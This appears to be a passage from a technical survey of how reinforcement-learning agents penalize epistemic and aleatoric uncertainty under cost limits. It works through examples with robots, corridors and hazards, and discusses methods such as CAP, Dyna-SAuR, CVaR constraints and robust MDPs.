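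The formulas do not support that conclusion. The "epistemic" term is the standard deviation among the critics. The "aleatoric" term adds up the sizes of a critic's weights, so it has the same value in every state and can't indicate where traffic is more random. In the bus agent it is also a bonus, so it raises the estimated value instead of lowering it. When a more closely matched comparison removed only this bonus, the reward improved in all three runs, by about 262,000 on average. It is therefore doubtful that the "Epistemic-Only" agent collapsed because it lacked the "aleatoric" term. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not show that the design separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

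Many agents contain an uncertainty penalty that isn't labelled as one. To avoid overestimating, an agent often trains its critics towards the lowest of their estimates. The lowest estimate equals the average minus a deduction that depends on how much the critics disagree. If two critics estimate −2 and 2, the deduction is 2, and if both estimate 1, it is 0. The clearest result is that this penalty made the bus agent far too pessimistic in its noisy setting. Replacing the lowest estimate with the average increased the agent's reward by about 24,000 and changed the average error of its value estimates from −673 to +16.

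*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) applies a similar penalty offline. It subtracts κ times the standard deviation of an ensemble's value estimates, and Upadhyay calls this standard deviation epistemic uncertainty. The method also computes the gap between a high estimate of a state's value and an average one, which Upadhyay calls aleatoric. But the loss fits both estimates to the values of the different actions recorded in similar states, and each of those values is already an average over random outcomes. The gap would therefore be large where some recorded actions are much better than others, even if their outcomes were not random.

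Upadhyay tried several values of κ and concluded that no single value suits every task. Raising κ from 0 to 1 reduced the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one Walker2d dataset and from 58.1 to 13.7 on one Hopper dataset. Choosing κ separately for each of four tasks gave an average of 59.4, compared with 57.7 without the κ penalty. Each setting had only one training run, so a difference that small could easily be due to luck.

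### Penalties on cost, and cutoffs

For agents with a cost limit, Ma and colleagues' Conservative and Adaptive Penalty (CAP) adds κ times the estimated uncertainty to the estimated cost. The identity for returns explains the form of this sum, because it also holds for costs. G is then the model's error about the expected future cost, and adding at least γ|G| to the cost of each step gives an upper bound on the true total cost.

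The meaning of the sum depends on the uncertainty estimate used in it. Suppose states X and Y are the entrances to two corridors, each with an estimated cost of 8. The limit is 9 and κ is 1.

| Uncertainty estimate | Total for X | Total for Y | Corridors within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest learned deviation | 10 | 8.1 | Y |
| Largest pairwise difference | 8 | 12 | X |
| Full ensemble deviation | 10 | 10 | neither |

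All three robots use the same rule, κ and predictions. The first avoids corridor X, where the amount of noise is predictable, and enters corridor Y, where its models disagree. The second does the opposite, and the third avoids both. Further experience would lead the second and third robots to enter Y if it brought their models into agreement. It would never lead the first and third robots to enter X if the noise there is real.

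Other methods, such as MOReL, use uncertainty as a cutoff. As Ni and colleagues describe it, any imagined step on which the ensemble members disagree by more than a threshold leads to a dead end with a large penalty. Disagreement below the threshold carries no penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty is better in this respect because it lets the agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

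*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a method that uses a cutoff on epistemic uncertainty for safety during training. It learns a filter that replaces a dangerous action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. The filter trains entirely inside the learned model. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that is both free of failure and sufficiently certain. A step that fails either condition earns −1/(1 − γ) and ends the trip. A step is sufficiently certain if the epistemic part of the prediction's entropy is below a threshold. By that definition, a corridor with well-understood noise, like X, would be open to the robot, while one like Y would be closed until the robot learned more about it.

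The formula does not distinguish between falling over and entering an unfamiliar state. With γ at 0.99, each of them costs 100. If the filter leaves the region after T steps, its total discounted reward is

(1 − 2γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

A total of 0 corresponds to T = 69, whether the robot is 69 steps from a fall or from a place it has never visited. The formula also doesn't include the amount of cost, so a designer can't use it to allow one minor collision per trip, as they could with a sum like CAP's.

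Eisele and colleagues report that treating the unknown as a failure reduced failures during training at least a hundredfold compared with established safe-learning methods. They tested it on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on a simulated walking robot. As the robot gathers data, the model's predictions become certain for more of the robot's surroundings, and the filter gradually allows more actions.

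They also state the main condition, that the model must be accurate wherever it counts as certain. A cutoff on disagreement between ensemble members can't guarantee this, because the members may all make the same error, as straight-line models of braking distance would.

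## What a limit on cost gives an agent reason to penalize

An uncertainty penalty reduces the reward an agent earns, because it rules out plans that would have been safe. Whether the penalty is worth the lost reward depends on the kind of limit the agent has to meet. The usual limit, on expected cost, gives little reason for a penalty.

### When the average is enough

Suppose a robot's expected cost must not exceed 20 per trip, and its beliefs are calibrated. The probabilities used to calculate the expected cost already reflect both chance and ignorance, so neither needs further adjustment. A plan with an expected cost of 15 meets the limit, but a penalty of 6 for uncertainty would raise the total to 21 and make the robot reject the plan for no reason.

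The robot does have to average over whole trips, not single steps. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an unknown model that stays fixed for the whole run from one that is redrawn at every step. We can adapt its example to a robot stuck in mud. Each step in the mud has a cost of 1, and the robot stays stuck with a fixed but unknown probability, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If each step's cost counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the expected total is 2.56. A robot that used the average probability of 0.5 at every step would calculate 1.82, because it would underestimate the chance of being stuck for a long time. Ignorance can therefore raise the expected cost itself, even if it deserves no extra penalty.

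### Two hazards with the same average

As a thought experiment, imagine two floors, each 100 steps across. On the first, hazard A, loose stones scrape the robot with a probability of 0.1 at each step, independently of the other steps, and each scrape adds a cost of 1. The robot thinks there is a 10% chance that the second, hazard B, is too rough for its wheels. If it is, every step adds a cost of 1. If it isn't, the crossing adds no cost.

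At every step, the robot's forecast is the same on both floors, and the expected total is 10 on each. But the total for hazard A is usually close to 10, while for hazard B it is either 0 or 100. The standard deviation is 3 for A and 30 for B, and the chance of a total above 20 is about 0.0008 for A and 0.1 for B.

The totals differ because independent errors partly cancel, while errors with a common cause add up. If independent noise contributes a variance of s² to the cost of each step, and one fixed unknown fact contributes u², then over n steps

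variance of the total = n s² + n² u².

The variance per step is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both hazards. For hazard A it is all noise, so the total variance is 100 × 0.09 = 9. For hazard B it all comes from the unknown fact, so the total variance is 100² × 0.09 = 900. Over 100 steps, shared ignorance with a standard deviation of 0.03 per step adds as much variance to the total as independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. This gives a designer a good reason to penalize epistemic uncertainty more heavily than noise.

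Strictly, though, the total varies more for hazard B because the costs of different steps are dependent, and ignorance does not always make them dependent. If the floor consisted of 100 tiles, each with an independent 10% chance of being rough, the robot would be just as ignorant at each step, but the total would vary no more than for hazard A. Chance can also make the costs dependent. If a storm strikes on a random 10% of days and makes every step cost 1, the total varies as much as for hazard B, even if the robot knows the exact probability of a storm.

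### Four kinds of limit

The table compares the storm with the two hazards under four quantities that a designer might limit.

| Quantity to limit | Hazard A | Storm | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, averaged over chance and beliefs | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of a total above 20 | 0.0008 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes | 15.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Expected cost in the worst plausible model | 10 | 10 | 100 |

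A robot that may overspend its budget of 20 on at most 5% of trips can cross only the floor with loose stones. This kind of limit doesn't depend on how much the robot overspends. If a rough floor cost 1,000 instead of 100, the probability of overspending would still be 0.1, but the average cost of the worst tenth of trips, known as conditional value at risk or CVaR, would rise to 1,000.

Neither of these limits distinguishes the storm from the rough floor. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) explains why. It proves that the average of the worst tenth equals the expected cost against an adversary who can change the robot's beliefs about the model, the probabilities within each model, or both, as long as no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely. For hazard B, the adversary raises the belief that the floor is rough from 10% to 100%. For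 the storm, it raises the chance of a storm tenfold. If the robot thought it 50% likely that the route was exposed to storms, and storms struck exposed routes on 20% of days, the adversary could double the first probability and multiply the second by five. The robot therefore has equal reason to avoid a bad total whatever its source.

An agent can also have a costly tail without being ignorant of anything. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example with the same numbers as the storm: 90 of 100 runs cost nothing and 10 cost 100 each. They also tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25 per run. The worst tenth of runs cost, on average, between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The mean over all runs was also over budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task. In the ninth, the mean was 19, but the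 worst tenth of runs averaged 139.

Stricter limits did not solve the problem in navigation. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of constraints, some aimed directly at the tail, and the reward collapsed before the tail came within budget. But on simulated walking and running tasks, several methods controlled the tail while keeping the reward high, including training an ordinary expected-cost agent with a lower budget. A designer worried about rare large costs may therefore not need an uncertainty term if the agent can find behavior that is both safe and rewarding.

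The last row of the table requires a different meaning of "expected cost". Wendl and colleagues, like many other researchers on safe exploration, average only over chance in the real environment, not over the agent's beliefs. For hazard B, that average is either 0 or 100, and the robot does not know which. Its own average of 10 is therefore the wrong number to compare with the limit, and it must allow for its ignorance in some other way.

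One way is to require the policy to meet the limit in every plausible model. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw a finite number of models and accept a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in each of them. If the robot draws models according to its beliefs about hazard B, five draws have only a 41% chance of including the rough floor, and it takes 29 to raise that chance above 95%. Vignola and colleagues use the same kind of calculation to find how many models they need for at least one to be close to the truth. They acknowledge that this number can be large, but far fewer were enough in their experiments.

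*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) requires every constraint to hold in the worst case and also maximizes the worst-case reward. It gives the example of a robot whose equipment ages after training.

Planning for the worst case ignores how likely each model is. On the floor with 100 separate tiles, the robot would have to plan for all of them being rough, at a cost of 100, although the probability of this is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A designer can avoid this by using the robot's degrees of belief, either to leave very unlikely combinations out of the set of plausible models or to require the limit to hold with, say, 95% probability over the models. Benyamine and colleagues call the second approach percentile optimization when it is applied to rewards.

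### Risks added up step by step

Most of these limits apply to the total cost, but many agents add a penalty at each step. Depeweg and colleagues weight the epistemic and aleatoric variances of each step's cost separately, take the square root of the weighted sum, and add up the results over the trip. With both weights at 1, the penalty is 100 × 0.3 = 30 for both hazard A and hazard B, while the true standard deviations of the total are 3 and 30. With the aleatoric weight at 0, the penalties are 0 and 30, which are closer to the true values. But the storm then also gets a penalty of 0, although its standard deviation is 30.

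Depeweg and colleagues chose this sum because a low risk at every step guarantees a low risk in total, but the reverse does not hold, as hazard A shows. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, object that the sum covers only individual rewards. They instead apply a risk-averse utility function to the total, in one of two ways. The first applies the function to each possible total and averages the results. The second applies it to the expected total in each model, so the agent is averse only to differences between models.

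For costs, their exponential function gives

adjusted cost = (1/b) ln E[exp(b × cost)],

where a larger b means more aversion to risk. With b at 0.05, the first version gives 10.2 for hazard A and 55.1 for both the storm and hazard B. The second gives 10 for hazard A and the storm, and 55.1 for hazard B. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe the first version as sensitive only to chance, but this is a mistake. Hazard B involves no chance once the model is known, and the first version still raises its cost from 10 to 55.1.

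Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes returned to the problem in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022), which treats both kinds of uncertainty alike at every step. The agent trains on simulated experience in which bad next states are more likely than its ensemble predicts. If the predictions and the disagreement among them are both normally distributed, focusing on the worst tenth of next states lowers the agent's estimate by about 1.75 × √(epistemic variance + aleatoric variance), multiplied by how strongly value depends on the state, so swapping the two variances makes no difference.

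Applying this measure step by step gives a total of 100 for both hazards A and B, because the worst tenth of outcomes at every step has a cost of 1. The true averages for the worst tenth of crossings are 15.5 for A and 100 for B. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that stepwise risk can be too conservative and is hard to interpret. They prefer it because it discourages the agent from going outside its data at any step, and because simulating whole trips would let the model's errors build up.

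Their experiments suggest that the kind of aversion that helped depended on the task. On a currency-trading task with random exchange rates, the average result in the worst tenth of runs was 64.0 with the full method, 61.3 with a single model in place of the ensemble, and 31.4 with no risk aversion. A single model provides no ensemble disagreement to penalize, so nearly all the gain came from aversion to chance. Risk aversion also lowered the average over all runs from 99.7 to 78.8. On simulated robots without random forces, where the agent was judged by its average reward, training without risk aversion failed on several datasets. The method seems to have helped there by keeping the agent away from situations where the model was wrong.

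Some methods go further and assume that the unknown model changes during the run. *RASR* (2022), which combines both kinds of uncertainty in one objective, is one of them. For hazard B, this would mean redrawing the floor's roughness at each step, which turns hazard B into hazard A. A designer would then calculate a 0.0008 chance of overspending when the true chance is 0.1. The assumption does make the problem easier to solve. Finding the policy that does best on average for a fixed unknown model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, but standard step-by-step methods work if the model is redrawn at each step.

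*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes a 2005 result by Iyengar that, in the worst case, an adversary who may change the model at every visit does at least as much harm as one who must keep it fixed. Allowing changes is therefore a cautious simplification when the limit is on the worst case, but it can be dangerous when the limit is on the probability of overspending.

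### When the beliefs are not sound

So far the robot's beliefs have been sound. An agent with unsound beliefs may have reason to penalize uncertainty even under a limit on expected cost. One reason is model exploitation, in which the agent picks plans because it has underestimated their cost.

Bayes' rule corrects this error without a separate penalty. Suppose the true costs of plans are normally distributed around 10 with a variance of 1. Two plans each have a measured cost of 8, with an error variance of 0.25 for the familiar plan and 4 for the unfamiliar one. The best estimates of their true costs are 8.4 for the familiar plan and 9.6 for the unfamiliar one, so the correction raises the unfamiliar plan's cost more, as a penalty would. But if both measured costs were 12, the best estimates would be 11.6 and 10.4, so the correction would lower the unfamiliar plan's cost more. A penalty that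 can only add to the cost is therefore a rough substitute for this calculation, and it works best for plans with the lowest measured costs.

Depeweg and colleagues report evidence that such a substitute helps. On a simulated industrial system, a policy that ignored risk had a much higher real cost than its model predicted. Penalizing only the epistemic part gave the best trade-off between real cost and the model's error, and adding the aleatoric part made that trade-off worse. On a simulated wind turbine, penalizing the aleatoric part too gave the best trade-offs, because turbulence raised the average cost. They also prove that the epistemic variance equals the expected squared error of the model's predicted costs if the true system is a random draw from the agent's beliefs. If that assumption held exactly, the predicted costs would also be right on average, and a limit on expected cost would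 need no penalty.

How an agent combines estimates also affects how cautious it is. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) criticizes agents that take the lowest of several value estimates separately for each action. Suppose one estimate gives two actions values of 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. Taking the lowest value for each action gives 0 for both. But an agent that picks between them with equal probability can expect 5 whichever estimate is right. The paper's method finds the worst case over sets of values for all the actions together, so it can account for one unknown fact making one action worse and the other better.

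A harder problem is that the truth may lie outside every possibility the agent considers. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward where ensemble members or annotators disagree, and explicitly assumes that the reward's error is bounded by a function that rises with disagreement. Vignola and colleagues similarly assume that the real dynamics belong to a known class of functions and stay within a known distance of the initial model.

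The risk that such assumptions fail is a reason for caution, but it doesn't justify a penalty proportional to disagreement, because disagreement can't reveal an error that every member shares. A designer could instead lower the limit by a fixed margin, for example from 20 to 15, or test the robot in conditions that none of its models was trained on.

### Avoidance that keeps itself going

A penalty on ignorance can also keep an agent from learning. In the earlier example, the delivery robot has a limit of 10 and faces an unfamiliar corridor with an estimated cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 4. If the penalty's coefficient κ is 0.4, the total is 9.6, so the robot enters and soon becomes less uncertain. If κ is 0.6, the total is 10.4, so the robot stays out. Its uncertainty then remains at 4, and it makes the same decision on every later trip.

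If the robot underestimates the cost of a corridor, it goes in and finds out, but if it overestimates the cost, it stays away and never corrects the error. More data of the usual kind will not help, as the discussion of acquisition classes showed. Chenreddy and Delage give the example of a cautious operator who always replaces a machine early, so that even very long records contain almost nothing about how old machines behave. An agent trained on those records will be very uncertain about running a machine for longer, and a penalty on that uncertainty will lead it to replace machines early too.

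Eriksson and Dimitrakakis also conclude that policies averse to epistemic risk explore less, although the risk-averse and neutral agents behaved almost identically in their grid-world experiment. Ni and colleagues show the effect more clearly with a slot-machine example. They prove that when data are as one-sided as in that example, an adaptive agent that maximizes its average reward can outperform the cautious one by a guaranteed margin.

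Vignola and colleagues try to prevent the problem by adding a second constraint that requires the agent to gather enough information on each trip. The agent explores only when its preferred policy would not provide enough information, and it must still stay within the cost limit in every sampled model. This works only if some policy is both informative and safe in all of them. In Tetteh and Fleming's method, the agent gets a bonus for uncertain actions while collecting data, but not when training its final policy. The bonus gives the agent a reason to visit unfamiliar states, though those visits may be costly.

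An agent that can retreat can often learn at a lower cost. The earlier figures for hazard B assumed that the robot would always finish the crossing. If it can turn back freely, it can take one step and leave if that step costs anything. Its expected cost is then 0.1, its highest possible cost is 1, and it can cross safely nine times in ten. Crossing the floor with loose stones still costs 10 on average, because the first step doesn't help predict the next. A penalty based on the full crossing would have kept the robot off the floor with the lower expected cost.

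The advantage disappears if the harm is irreversible or shows up late. If the rough floor damaged the wheels and the robot discovered this only on the far side, it would learn nothing from the first step, and the cost would again be 0 or 100. Someone would have to inspect the floor or send a cheaper robot first.
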